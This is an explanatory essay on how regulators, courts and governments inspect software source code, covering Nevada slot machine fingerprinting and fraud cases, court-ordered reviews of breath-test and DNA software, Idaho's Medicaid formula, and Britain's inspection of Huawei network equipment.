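The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Technical Standards for Gaming Devices and Associated Equipment* (2026) requires a machine to check its software against the approved version whenever it starts up or somebody opens its door. The machine must also calculate the software's fingerprints on demand, so that an agent can compare them with those on the certificate.

A toy video poker program illustrates this comparison. It consists of a list of four prizes: 1 coin for a pair of jacks, 6 for a flush, 9 for a full house and 800 for a royal flush. The fingerprint starts at 0, and "mod" again means keeping only the remainder.

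```
for each number in the program:
    fingerprint = (fingerprint × 31 + number) mod 997
```

The result is 1 after the first prize, then 37, 159, and finally 744, which the state records as the program's fingerprint. If a casino employee secretly cuts the top prize to 400 coins, the fingerprint becomes 344, and an agent who compares the two numbers can tell that the program has changed.

Now suppose that the manufacturer mistakenly typed 6 instead of 9 for the full house before approval, although the help screen shows 9, and the laboratory missed it. The state would record the faulty program's fingerprint, 651, so every machine in Nevada running the program would pass the check while underpaying full houses.

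With only 997 possible fingerprints, a cheat could easily find a different program that also gives 744. Nevada uses SHA-1, a standard method with about 1.5 × 10^48 possible fingerprints. In 2017 researchers made two different files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint, but they designed both files themselves. A casino employee would have to match a fingerprint already on record, which is much harder. The weakness matters more if a dishonest programmer at the manufacturer can prepare an innocent version and a crooked one together.

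A rigged machine might also display a stored answer. Nevada therefore requires a second kind of fingerprint, which the machine must calculate using a new key that the agent can supply. A rigged machine could still calculate this fingerprint from a spare copy of the approved program. Older rules reduced this risk by requiring the fingerprinting routine to be stored on a chip that could not be altered inside the machine. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Proposed Amendments to Technical Standards for Gaming Devices and Associated Equipment* (2026) struck out that requirement, and the standard adopted in February 2026 requires only protection from unauthorized alteration.

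### American Coin's altered machines

American Coin, a Las Vegas company that ran video poker and keno machines in places such as bars, was involved in a fraud much like the one in the toy example. In 1989 Nevada regulators accused it of using altered programs that kept players from winning top jackpots, and it lost its licence. Larry Volk, a programmer who had worked on the machines, was expected to testify but was shot dead in 1990.

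Players would have struggled to prove the fraud from their losses. In ordinary video poker, a royal flush comes up about once in 40,000 hands, and an honest machine will go 40,000 hands without one about 37 percent of the time. Inspection before approval could not have caught the fraud either, because the company did not submit its altered programs. Investigators had to compare chips taken from the machines with the approved version. It is unclear whether a tip or a routine check first led them to the machines.

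Nevada's agents can seize a gambling machine on the spot. Under Nevada Revised Statutes *463.305* (2020), anyone who operates an unapproved machine, or an approved one with an unapproved significant modification, faces discipline. The state does not have to prove that the change cheated anybody. Companies have far more to fear than a fine, because losing their licence would end their business in the state.

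### When the inspector is the cheat

An agent who distrusts a machine's own report can take out the chip and read it with the Board's equipment, but then has to trust the equipment. Ron Harris, a programmer in the Board's electronics division, exploited that trust in the early 1990s. His job included looking for ways to cheat the machines. He altered a device that agents used to test chips in casinos so that it put his code on the chips it tested. Machines with his code paid out when someone inserted coins in a particular sequence, and accomplices collected the winnings.

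Harris later turned to keno, in which players bet on numbers that the machine will draw. His job gave him access to the random number generator's code, which he used to write a program that predicted the draws. In January 1995 an accomplice, Reid McNeal, won $100,000 at a casino in Atlantic City. The casino became suspicious because McNeal had no identification and seemed oddly calm. Investigators found that Harris was staying at the same hotel, and he eventually went to prison.

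The keno machine was running its normal software, so its fingerprint would have matched. An unusual win exposed the scheme; otherwise, Harris might have continued for years. He misused code that he was authorized to read as a regulator's employee, whereas owners who resist disclosure usually warn about leaks to rivals or hackers.

Eddie Tipton held a similar position of trust as information security director of the Multi-State Lottery Association, which serves American state lotteries. He wrote software that some of them used to draw winning numbers, and he hid code in it that produced numbers he could predict. The code did this on only three dates a year, and only if they fell on certain weekdays and the software ran after a certain time in the evening. A laboratory that tested the output on a randomly chosen day would have had less than a 1 percent chance of picking one of those dates.

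In December 2010 Tipton bought a ticket in Iowa that won a jackpot of about $16.5 million. Almost a year later, lawyers tried to claim the prize for a trust without saying who had bought the ticket, and the Iowa Lottery refused to pay. Investigators released the shop's security video in 2014, and people who knew Tipton recognised him. A jury convicted him of fraud in 2015, before anyone had found the code.

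Forensic examiners later found the code on a computer that Wisconsin had kept after using it for its draws. Tipton pleaded guilty in 2017. According to investigators, he had added the code after an outside firm audited the machine. If so, someone other than Tipton could have discovered the change by comparing the machine's software with the audited version.

Nevada's 2026 standard addresses part of this risk by requiring machines approved from January 2027 to use a random number generator designed to resist prediction even by someone who learns its internal state. This would make Harris's keno scheme much harder, because knowing how the generator works would no longer be enough. The requirement would not stop a programmer from replacing the generator on chosen dates, as Tipton did.

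The same revision relaxed some controls on people with access to the servers behind networked games. The old rules generally required a second log of their visits, on a computer they could not reach, unless the main log was unalterable. The rules also required a dedicated camera for some systems. The new standard drops both requirements, and requires the operator to protect the log in a way that the Board's chair accepts. It still requires two people for the highest level of access. This is a sensible precaution, since Harris and Tipton are not known to have needed a second insider to alter the software, although both used accomplices to collect money.

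### Who checks the laboratory?

Laboratories that test slot machines have the same conflict of interest as those that test voting machines. The Nevada Gaming Commission tries to contain it with rules that go well beyond those that applied to American voting machine laboratories before 2007. A laboratory may not own a stake in a manufacturer or help to design its games. For one year, an employee who comes from a manufacturer may not test anything he worked on there. The laboratory must tell the Nevada Gaming Control Board about serious faults it discovers after certification, and Board staff can enter its premises at any time.

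These rules did not prevent a failure in 2018 by Gaming Laboratories International, one of the industry's largest testing companies. According to the Nevada Appeal, the company admitted certifying a casino system made by Interblock without the required independent testing. Among other things, it had not checked whether the system worked with the cashless payment system it was meant to use. The company agreed to up to three Board inspections a year. KNPR (2018) reports that the settlement was $125,000, while the Nevada Appeal reports $150,000.

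According to KNPR, this was the first time Nevada had disciplined a testing laboratory. That could mean that laboratories rarely break the rules or that the Board rarely catches them. The fine was small, but the case shows the value of making a laboratory certify that it ran specific tests. The Board would have found it harder to prove a breach if the certificate had only expressed confidence in the product.

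### Near misses and the meaning of fairness

Nevada's dispute with Universal, a Japanese-owned manufacturer, was different because the company's programs were working as it intended. In October 1988 the Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that Universal had 15,000 of the roughly 100,000 slot machines in the state. If a player bet on two lines of a five-line machine, those two came up at random, but the program could show a jackpot on the three lines she had not paid for. She would think she had just missed a big win and might bet more next time.

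It is unclear what first prompted the state to review the feature. Investigators did not need an odd win or forensic work to prove a secret alteration, but the approval process had not kept the machines off casino floors. In 1989 the Commission ordered Universal to alter the machines by the end of the year. Casinos could keep using unaltered ones until then, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Misleading Slot Machines Retrofitted, Nevada Says*. New Jersey also took action. Universal replied that all slot machines contained some kind of near miss.

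The company had a point. Many machines use a "virtual reel", a list of numbers longer than the reel the player sees. Suppose a reel has 22 positions, the program picks from 64 numbers, and the designer assigns one number to the jackpot symbol and six to each of the blanks directly above and below it. The jackpot symbol will then stop just above or below the winning line, on average, twelve times for every time it lands on the line. If every position were equally likely, the ratio would be two to one.

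These near misses are a design choice, because the designer could move the extra numbers to blanks elsewhere on the reel without changing the chance of winning. At the hearings in 1988 and 1989, manufacturers' representatives implied that near misses were a known side effect of virtual reels, but transcripts of the Board's 1983 hearings contradict that. Nevada stopped Universal from choosing a misleading display after the program had decided that a spin had lost, but it let other manufacturers produce near misses by weighting the reels.

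Players could not see those weights, but Kevin Harrigan and Mike Dixon, of the University of Waterloo in Canada, used Ontario's freedom-of-information law to get design documents for approved slot machines. These documents, called PAR sheets, list a game's symbols, their weights and its prizes. Harrigan and Dixon reported in 2009 that machines that looked identical could have very different paybacks. The weights also made near misses more common than a player would expect from looking at the reels. Some payouts that the machines presented as wins were smaller than the bet, so the player lost money.

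On average, a regular player loses money three times as fast on a machine that returns 85 percent of each bet as on one that returns 95 percent. She could in theory measure this payback by playing, but the results of single spins vary widely. If they typically vary by ten times the stake, she needs about 40,000 spins to estimate the payback to within roughly five percentage points. That takes 67 hours at ten spins a minute, and she would have to repeat it for each machine. The design sheet, which contains no source code, states the payback directly.

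Harrigan and Dixon found that Ontario's rules allowed designs that could mislead players, not that the machines had broken those rules. Neither a laboratory nor a fingerprint check would report such designs as a fault. The trade magazine Casino Enterprise Management argued in 2007 that regulators have no more business dictating how a game looks than choosing a casino's carpet, although it accepted that they should prevent deception. That argument is reasonable for flashing lights and music but weak for weighted reels, because the player sees a reel with 22 positions and has no way to know that some are far more likely than others.

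Nevada's 2026 standard defines deception slightly more broadly. The Nevada Gaming Control Board now prohibits machines from making an outcome seem more likely than it is, for example with the words "due" or "ready to hit". After a player picks a prize, the game may not show a losing choice that the player had no chance of picking. Every symbol on a reel must generally be available for random selection, but the symbols need not be equally likely. Machines that imitate live games such as card games must match the real odds or disclose the difference. This rule does not apply to reel slots, and the Commission's list of facts that machines must show players does not include the payback percentage.

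## Code opened by court order: breath tests, DNA software and benefit formulas

A person on trial can sometimes get the source code of software that produced evidence against them. They do this through discovery, the process in which each side in a court case can ask for material it needs to test the other side's claims. The defendant's lawyer requests the code, usually with an expert's statement about why it matters, and the owner typically objects that it is a trade secret. If the judge finds the need genuine, she can order the owner to hand over the code under a protective order, which sets out who may see it, where, and for what purpose. The judge can hold anyone who breaks the protective order in contempt of court.

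The terms of access can make a code review useless. *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), by the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, describes a long negotiation over access to the source code of TrueAllele, a DNA analysis program. Its maker, Cybergenetics, offered to let a defence expert look at the 170,000 lines of code under video surveillance, with only pen and paper for notes. The expert would have automatically owed $1 million for any breach. The company's co-founder, Mark Perlin, estimated that one person would need about eight and a half years to read all the code. The defence wanted its expert to be able to run software on the code and copy relevant lines into a sealed report, and agreed to exclude anybody with an interest in a competing product. The judges found the defence's terms reasonable. They noted that a Californian court that handles some of the world's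 most valuable patent disputes has no automatic fine in its model order.

Court-ordered code review is adversarial. A defence expert has every reason to look for faults, unlike a laboratory hired by the manufacturer. The other side's experts can then reply, and a judge decides whether a fault matters.

### New Jersey's breath tester

New Jersey's police used Draeger's Alcotest 7110 to measure drivers' alcohol levels. The state had bought it under a contract that prohibited reverse engineering, according to Forensic Research Group's *The Untestable Drunk Driving Test* (2010). Twenty drivers challenged the machine. Draeger at first refused to show its code but later joined the case, and in April 2007 the Supreme Court of New Jersey ordered a review. Its order, *State v. Chun* (2007), required the drivers to pay for an independent software firm, allowed Draeger to object to their choice, and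 gave the firm 90 days to report. Two firms eventually examined the code, one for each side.

The Alcotest measures each breath twice, once with infrared light and once with a fuel cell that reacts to alcohol. A driver normally gives two breaths. If the results differ too much, the machine requires a third, which makes six readings. It should then report the lowest acceptable reading, dropping the third decimal place. But the programmer had set aside space for only four readings, so the machine overwrote the second fuel cell reading.

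Suppose the first breath gives 0.110 and 0.111, the second gives 0.081 on infrared and 0.079 on the fuel cell, and the third gives 0.082 and 0.083. The first breath is too far from the others to count. The lowest remaining reading is 0.079, so the machine should report 0.07, under the legal limit of 0.08. But it has lost that reading, so it uses 0.081 and reports 0.08.

Draeger's own expert found this error. All six readings still appeared correctly on the printout, so in *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (2008) the Supreme Court of New Jersey did not throw out the results but told the state to recalculate every three-breath result with a worksheet. A lawyer could in principle have caught the error from a printout, but only by working out how the machine was supposed to choose among the readings.

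Both firms also missed an adjustment to the fuel cell reading. Because fuel cells read low as they age, the program could raise that reading by up to a quarter of the gap between it and the infrared reading. Draeger had promoted the two measurements as independent. The reviewers learned of the adjustment only when Draeger's programmer mentioned it near the end of his testimony.

The drivers' expert said the code contained thousands of errors, but the judges regarded most of them as matters of style. They upheld the machine mainly because it correctly measured samples with a known alcohol content. That is a good reason to trust its sensors but a weaker one to trust the rest of the program, since a test on one known sample will not expose a fault that appears only after a third breath.

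The court also rejected a change unrelated to bad programming. The state had doubled the amount by which readings could differ before the machine required a third breath. The retired judge who heard the evidence had objected to this in February 2007, before the drivers' experts had the code. The court restored the narrower range and made the state recheck old results against it.

In 2013 twenty defendants argued that the state had not revised the software as ordered. Insurance Journal's *New Jersey High Court Upholds Reliability of Alcotest* (2013) reports that the court again upheld the machine. A larger failure involved calibration, and reading the code could not have revealed it. The 2008 ruling had required the state to recalibrate each machine every six months, and prosecutors later accused a police sergeant, Marc Dennis, of skipping a temperature check during calibration. In 2018 the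 Supreme Court of New Jersey barred the use of results from machines he had handled as evidence, which affected more than 20,000 tests.

### Minnesota's 4,200 requests

Minnesota drivers could get code more easily. In one 2009 appeal, a driver needed only a "minimally sufficient showing of relevancy", according to K&L Gates' *Freeman v. Comm'r of Public Safety* (2009). Trial courts granted requests for the code of CMI's Intoxilyzer 5000EN in more than 4,200 cases. The state's highest court eventually sent the challenges to a single judge, who heard evidence in December 2010.

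The drivers hired Computer Forensic Services to analyse the code, which ran to more than 1,100 printed pages. The firm concluded that the machine gave valid readings. The drivers then relied on other experts. One had spent six and a half hours with the code, and the judge gave his experiments little weight because he had kept poor records of them. Another, who had worked on the firm's line-by-line review, said that a reading of 0.08 was accurate only to within 10 percent and that the machine should print this margin. The judge thought that was a question of policy, unrelated to the code.

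The one fault that did matter was in how much breath the software required. The machine normally needed 1.1 litres, but one version of the software could require about 1.8 litres from someone who blew very hard. If the driver gave less, the machine would report a "deficient sample", and police could charge the driver with refusing the test. The judge barred prosecutors from relying on such a report unless other evidence showed that the driver was at fault. The Minnesota Supreme Court's *In Re: Source Code Evidentiary Hearings* (2012) upheld his rulings, with three justices dissenting. MPR News' *Minn. court says Intoxilyzer is reliable* (2012) reports that more than 4,000 cases then went back to local courts.

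The drivers probably did not need the code to find this fault. State forensic staff had been corresponding with CMI since 2006 about the software's rules for accepting a breath, and had reproduced the problem by blowing into the machine. The litigation gave drivers a way to use the fault in their defence, but the argument lasted six years. As far as the drivers' own firm could tell, the machine measured alcohol correctly.

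### What a likelihood ratio means

Laboratories use DNA software for samples that contain very little DNA or a mixture from several people. The software calculates a likelihood ratio:

```
probability of this DNA data if the defendant contributed
---------------------------------------------------------
probability of this DNA data if an unrelated person did instead
```

A ratio above 1 is evidence that the DNA came from the defendant, and a ratio below 1 is evidence that it did not. In the New York case of Kevin Johnson, whom prosecutors charged with possessing two guns, the ratio for one gun was 156. If he had been one of 1,000 people equally likely, before the test, to have touched that gun, a ratio of 156 would raise the chance that he had touched it from 0.1 percent to about 13.5 percent. The ratio is easy to misread as odds of 156 to 1 that he had touched it.

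The program calculates a ratio at each of several places in the DNA, called loci, and multiplies the ratios together. Suppose four loci give 20, 30, 5 and 0.002. The product is 6, which New York's laboratory would describe as "limited" support for the prosecution. If the program drops the last locus, the result is 3,000, or "very strong" support. If it drops the second instead, the result is 0.2, which favours the defendant.

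### New York's undisclosed step

From 2011, New York City's crime laboratory used its own program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), in about 1,350 cases. For years the laboratory refused to show defence lawyers the code. In July 2016 a federal judge, Valerie Caproni, ruled in the case of a defendant named Johnson that the code was relevant to a hearing on the program's reliability, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code*. Nathaniel Adams, a computer scientist working for the defence, then found a function that removed loci with no notice to the user.

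At each locus, people carry different variants of the DNA, and the program had figures for how common each variant was in four population groups. The function added up the frequencies of the variants that appeared in the sample. If the total reached 97 percent in any group, it dropped the locus. *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* (Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues, 2019) suggests that the laboratory added this as a workaround because the totals sometimes exceeded 100 percent, which should be impossible. The laboratory had taken the program offline shortly after launch and changed it. It did not repeat the full validation study or tell the state commission that had approved the program. An official later said that this was unnecessary because the method was the same.

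Adams co-wrote the 2019 paper, which measured the function's effect. The team ran the program with the function on and off, using the 439 mixtures from the laboratory's own validation study. The function dropped data in 104 of them. Among 1,245 comparisons with people who had contributed, 36 moved to a different verbal category. The team also compared 40 of the affected mixtures with 700 people who had not contributed, and about 115 of these 28,000 comparisons changed category. Four people whom the program had correctly excluded became false matches, and five false matches became correct exclusions.

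These results do not support the claim two experts made to the court in *Pickett* that the function tended to exaggerate guilt. The paper's tables show that, among people who had not contributed DNA, about 70 of the category changes made them look less likely to have contributed and about 40 made them look more likely. Matthews and her colleagues found no sign that the laboratory meant to hurt defendants. But a defendant whose result changed for the worse had no way of knowing it, and the program did not quite follow the method the laboratory had described to the court and the public.

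The protective order barred Johnson's expert from discussing the code, so defendants in other cases could not use his findings. Caproni lifted the order in October 2017 at the request of the news organisation ProPublica, which published the code. Route Fifty's *Federal judge unseals New York crime lab's software for analyzing DNA evidence* (2017) reports that the laboratory still defended the program, which it had replaced with a newer one at the start of that year. Defence lawyers credit the expert's review with forcing the replacement. A Brooklyn judge had already excluded FST results from two cases in 2014, before any defence expert had seen the code.

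### Who found the errors in STRmix?

People often cite STRmix, a rival to TrueAllele, alongside FST as proof that courts should order disclosure of DNA software's source code. The *Pickett* opinion says in its opening pages that analysts discovered errors in 2015 after STRmix had to reveal its code, but much later in the opinion it says that testing had found those errors first.

The program's developers, STRmix (2021), list 14 coding faults in released versions. Users or the developers noticed three of them when ordinary work produced odd results. Parallel calculation, in which someone works out the program's intermediate steps separately and compares the numbers, revealed the other eleven. Outsiders had inspected the code three times without finding a fault that affected results, although the code contained some.

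Analysts at the state laboratory in Queensland, Australia, noticed the best-known fault while using the program. It affected 60 cases, and the laboratory reissued its statements in 24 of them. Some of the new statements gave the same figure as the old, because Australian laboratories report any ratio above 100 billion as 100 billion. The developers say that every correction came before trial and that no conviction was affected. They have an interest in saying so, but newspaper coverage that the defence side cited reported that the ratio in the most prominent case, a murder, appeared not to have changed.

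Adams, who had read STRmix's code too, testified that he learned important things from it that he could not have learned elsewhere. The protective order prevented him from saying what they were.

### Validation studies or code?

Perlin argued that a court could judge TrueAllele without its code. In a validation study, scientists test a program on many samples, often mixtures whose contributors they know. Cybergenetics pointed to more than 30 such studies, and the guidelines for American DNA laboratories call for testing rather than code review. Eighteen courts had agreed that the defence did not need the code. The history of STRmix partly supports this view. According to its developers, code review found none of the 14 known faults, while parallel calculation found 11. But the other three were found only when people noticed odd results in ordinary use.

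The defence experts replied that nobody knows the right answer for a likelihood ratio. A technician can check a breath tester's result against a blood test, but no measurement can show whether a ratio should have been 5,000 or 50,000. This is true, but a laboratory can still test a program by counting how often it implicates people whose DNA was not in the mixture. In New York's validation study, the rate was 0.03 percent.

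They also objected to who had done the testing. Perlin was an author of six of the seven peer-reviewed studies of TrueAllele and had advised on the seventh. Independent testers could resolve that objection without seeing the source code, if the company let them publish their results.

Their best argument is that software can change after it has been studied. The advocacy group Upturn told the court that the version of TrueAllele used on Pickett's sample was newer than every study of the program. A study can't show the effect of changes that programmers make later, as they did with FST. Retesting each version would help, but outsiders first have to learn that something has changed. With FST, reading the code and testing the program were far more useful together than either would have been alone. Adams discovered the change by reading the code. He and his colleagues then had to run the program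 to find out how much the change mattered, and they could switch the function off only because they had the code.

In February 2021 the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, ordered access to TrueAllele's code and to records of its bugs, tests and changes. To get such access, a defendant must show a particular need, specify the material sought, and accept reasonable protection for the owner. The court also criticised earlier rulings for citing one another instead of examining whether the code did what the company said. The decision did not establish that TrueAllele had a fault.

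Lawmakers have been slower. A bill to stop companies from using trade secrets to withhold forensic software from defendants lapsed in Congress in January 2025, after its third introduction. A committee of the federal courts published a draft Rule 707 in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. The rule would require machine-generated evidence presented without an expert to meet the same reliability standard as an expert's opinion. It would not require anyone to disclose code, and it would do little in cases like Pickett's, where an expert testified. In England, courts presume that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it was not. The Ministry of Justice asked in January 2025 whether to change this, after faulty accounting software helped convict hundreds of Post Office branch managers.

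### Idaho's disability budgets

Court-ordered disclosure went furthest in a case about a much simpler program, the formula Idaho used to set individual Medicaid budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. The budgets cover help with daily life. In 2011 some recipients learned that their budgets had fallen sharply. The state would not explain why and called the formula a trade secret. The recipients sued in federal court with the American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho, and in *K.W. v. Armstrong* the court made the state disclose the formula.

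The formula's arithmetic was easy to follow, but the way officials had derived it was flawed. They had discarded about two-thirds of their records because entries were missing or made no sense, and the records they used over-represented one part of the state. The plaintiffs' experts also found basic statistical flaws in the method. Unlike the journalists who tested France's welfare score, these experts could examine the data used to build the formula. With the formula alone, they could have recalculated a client's budget but not shown that the weights were unreliable.

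In March 2016 Judge B. Lynn Winmill ruled that the formula was so unreliable that it took away benefits arbitrarily, violating the constitutional right to due process. Idaho agreed to replace it in a settlement the following year.

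## Telecom equipment: Britain's inspection of Huawei code

Huawei, a Chinese company, makes equipment that carries phone calls and internet traffic on British networks. In November 2010 it opened a centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where specialists search the equipment's source code for security flaws. Huawei had agreed this with the British government, which wanted to limit the risk of relying on a Chinese supplier for critical networks. The Banbury team has worked for sixteen years and has examined dozens of products in a single year, whereas experts in American court cases typically studied one program for weeks or months.

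### Who ran the centre

Huawei owned and paid for the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), and employed its staff. In 2013 a parliamentary committee warned that Huawei was "effectively policing themselves", the Taipei Times (2016) reports. The committee wanted the staff to work for GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The UK government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), a review by the National Security Adviser, disagreed, arguing that Huawei employees could see all the code and talk to the engineers, while the company's confidentiality agreements with hundreds of suppliers would restrict outsiders.

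The review gave GCHQ the lead in choosing senior staff, and it proposed an Oversight Board to check the centre's competence and independence. A GCHQ executive chaired the Board and a Huawei executive was deputy chair. The centre's staff, who numbered 38 at the end of 2018, all needed the same security clearance as an intelligence officer. Three recruits failed the vetting in 2017 and had to leave.

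Huawei had less control over its inspectors than American voting machine makers had over theirs. GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) approved the list of products to examine, and the inspectors sent their findings to the NCSC, the network operators and Huawei at the same time. The Board published an annual report. GCHQ had the final say if members disagreed, but all of them, including those from Huawei, agreed to the reports from 2018 to 2021. Huawei's funding does not seem to have made the inspectors lenient, given how critical the reports were.

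The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017) still concluded that the centre had provided assurance that risks to national security were sufficiently mitigated. The Board's next four reports were much less reassuring.

| Year examined | Products evaluated | Main findings | Board's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 27 | Huawei could not reliably rebuild its own software; a critical component would lose normal support in 2020 | Only "limited assurance" |
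| 2018 | 39 | Several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues | Limited assurance; no material progress |
| 2019 | 42 | Significantly more vulnerabilities than in 2018; eight successful build matches | Limited assurance; limited progress |
| 2020 | 24 | Huawei repaired all the vulnerabilities that the centre reported | Specific faults repaired, but no overall improvement in quality |

### Seventy copies of one library

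The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* compares two versions of the software for a 4G base station, the equipment that connects phones to the network. The earlier version contained 70 full copies and 304 partial copies of OpenSSL, the encryption library that had the Heartbleed flaw. Anyone repairing a flaw in OpenSSL would have had to find every affected copy. The later version had only six full copies and 17 partial ones, but it still appeared to contain ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating back to 2006.

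Huawei's programmers also ignored the company's own rules about copying data in memory. Suppose a program reserves 8 bytes for a message and an attacker sends 20. A safe copying function checks the size and stops. An unsafe one writes all 20 bytes, overwriting whatever was in the next 12, which may let the attacker take control of the machine. On a circuit board that handled untrusted messages, the inspectors counted more than 5,000 calls to safe versions of one type of copying function and more than 600 to unsafe versions. They also found lines like this in the source code:

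```
#define SAFE_LIBRARY_memcpy(dest, destMax, src, count) memcpy(dest, src, count)
```

destMax is the size of the reserved space. The line makes the compiler replace a function that has "safe" in its name with an ordinary copy operation that ignores destMax. A reviewer reading the rest of the program would see only the safe-sounding name. The Board suspected that some programmers were deliberately disguising bad code instead of correcting it.

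The inspectors needed the source code to discover this disguise, but they counted the unsafe calls in the compiled program. Outsiders could also find outdated components by examining compiled software. In June 2019 the American security firm Finite State reported that it had scanned the compiled software of 558 Huawei products and found an average of 102 known vulnerabilities in each.

A visit by NCSC staff to Shenzhen in September 2017 revealed another problem. Many Huawei circuit boards ran another company's old operating system. That company would end normal support for it in 2020, but Huawei planned to keep the products in service for longer. All programs on this system shared the same memory, so a flaw in one could expose the rest. By the end of 2019, Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 17 percent of the affected boards in Britain. They dealt with another 35 percent in 2020,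 while 23 percent reached the end of their supported life, leaving a quarter still to fix.

The NCSC did not believe that the Chinese state had caused the defects, a point that Huawei's *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* (2019) repeats. Carelessness could plausibly explain 70 copies of a library. But an expert quoted in IT World Canada's *U.K. report find Huawei's software development still creates security risks* pointed out that nobody can be certain whether a programmer put in a vulnerability by accident or on purpose.

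### The missing build match

The centre first tried to match Huawei's source code to its compiled software in 2011. This failed because staff at Huawei's headquarters had been sending only part of the code. Huawei promised in December 2016 to provide all of it and finished doing so the following year. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* (2018) notes that every new package contained more code than the one it replaced. The centre's staff had therefore been inspecting incomplete programs for most of its first seven years.

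Having the full code did not solve the problem, because Huawei's own engineers could not reliably produce the same program twice. Their build computers contained files left over from earlier work. Some of their tools could give different results from the same source code, and components with the same version number could differ significantly. Comparing digital fingerprints, as Nevada does with slot machines, works only if there is a single approved program to compare with, but in 2019 four British operators were using five versions of Huawei's 5G base station software.

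Without a match between the source code and the program running on the network, finding no flaws in the source did not show that a product was safe. The program might still have a flaw, or malicious code added during compilation, that even a perfect review of the source would miss. If Huawei corrected a flaw in the code, nobody could be sure that the correction had reached every operator. The several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues reported in 2018 were still useful to operators, who could look for them in their own equipment.

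Huawei and the centre ran a trial on four products. By early 2018 they could reliably rebuild one, a piece of broadband equipment, but British operators could not install that version because it did not work with the rest of their networks. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020) records matches for eight product builds. Huawei also promised matches for official releases of all the network products it sold in Britain from December 2020.

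The NCSC doubted that this would last, because Huawei was producing the matches as a special project for Britain rather than as a routine part of its work. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) again reports eight builds and says that progress was in line with expectations. The Board published nothing after that to show whether Huawei kept its promise for the rest.

Inspection was better at getting individual faults repaired than at changing how Huawei worked. The NCSC's predecessor demanded better control of code and builds in 2010. In 2016 the centre described many of the remaining problems, and Huawei rejected its findings. After the 2018 report, Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years improving its software, but the NCSC said it had seen no credible plan. When Huawei repaired a set of critical flaws in broadband equipment in 2019, it added a command that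 could turn off other security checks.

### Why Britain removed Huawei from 5G

In January 2020, after two years of damning reports, the government decided that Huawei could supply up to 35 percent of the equipment in the outer parts of 5G networks, provided that inspections continued. On 14 July it announced that operators would have to remove all Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027.

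The Board had published no new findings in between, but in May the United States had restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology. The NCSC advised that Huawei would have to switch to unfamiliar components, and that Britain might no longer be able to check the results adequately. President Trump said the same day that he had personally persuaded many countries not to use Huawei. The Oversight Board said it had no input into the year's policy decisions.

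The sanctions argument was partly about inspection, because a centre set up to examine software would have had to do much more work on hardware. But the government would have had grounds to act at least a year earlier if the quality of Huawei's code had been the deciding factor.

The centre's findings had more influence on the legal order of October 2022. The UK government's *Designated Vendor Direction under section 105Z1 of the Communications Act 2003* cites the Board's reports from 2018 to 2021, along with the sanctions, the Chinese state's power over companies and the danger of depending on Huawei. The government issued the direction to 35 operators (*Huawei legal notices issued*, 2022). It also made inspection a legal requirement. Since April 2023, operators may use Huawei equipment that is not otherwise banned only if it has passed through a security evaluation, normally by the centre,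 and they reasonably consider it at least comparable in quality and security to other suppliers' equipment.

The public, however, has not seen the inspectors' findings since the 2021 report. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* cites a Telegraph report that Nadine Dorries, then the minister responsible, decided not to release the next one. TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence* reports that in June 2024 the government said the Board's work had ended and that "stronger departmental governance arrangements" had replaced it.

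The centre moved to a new company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, in November 2020, because American sanctions on Huawei's British arm had made it harder to obtain testing tools. CorpSignals' *Cyber Security Evaluations Limited* lists the company as active in Banbury, with a filing in December 2025. It is hard to find out whether operators are obeying the direction. Ofcom, the telecoms regulator, said in its reply to a *Freedom of Information request* (2026) that it did not hold a list of breaches. Ofcom collects information on compliance and reports to the minister, who decides whether an operator has broken the rules.

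### When the inspector is a rival state

A government that reads code to protect its own networks can also use what it learns to attack other networks. In June 2017 Reuters reported that Cisco, IBM, SAP and other Western companies had let Russian inspectors read the code of products such as firewalls in order to sell them in Russia. Russia's Federal Service for Technical and Export Control, a defence agency, reviewed 13 Western products between 1996 and 2013, and then carried out 28 reviews in three years. The Federal Security Service (FSB), which the United States accuses of hacking, also reviewed code. Symantec stopped cooperating because it thought one of the testing laboratories was too close to the Russian government.

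That October, Reuters reported that Hewlett Packard Enterprise had allowed a review of ArcSight, which the Pentagon used to detect attacks on its own networks. The company said the reviewers had worked under supervision at its premises outside Russia and could not take code away. Such precautions make copying a product hard, but a skilled reviewer can still remember a flaw. The laboratory's head said he had to tell the Russian government about vulnerabilities, but only after informing the developer and getting its permission.

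None of the officials who spoke to Reuters could point to a hack that these reviews had made possible. That is weak evidence of safety, since a spy agency would hide how it got its information, but the harm remains an allegation. In 2018 Congress required suppliers to tell the Pentagon if they had let foreign governments review certain code.

Western agencies also want source code for this purpose. According to documents that Edward Snowden leaked, America's National Security Agency broke into Huawei's servers and obtained source code, partly so that it could spy through Huawei equipment in other countries. GCHQ, which oversaw the work in Banbury, also gathers intelligence from foreign networks. In 2019 the centre found a flaw so serious that it delayed giving Huawei the full details until British operators could protect themselves. No public evidence shows that GCHQ exploited the centre's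 findings, but Huawei's foreign customers would have had to trust GCHQ not to do so.

### Trade agreements that forbid demands for code

Companies also fear that governments will pass their code to local competitors. In late 2014 China told its banks' computer equipment suppliers to hand over source code, then suspended the rules in April 2015 after foreign protests. That October, the United States and eleven other Pacific countries concluded a trade agreement that restricted such demands. The United States later withdrew, but the clause remains in the agreement's successor, the CPTPP, which took effect in 2018. The USMCA, between the United States, Mexico and Canada, has had a broader version since 2020.

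| | CPTPP | USMCA |
|---|---|---|
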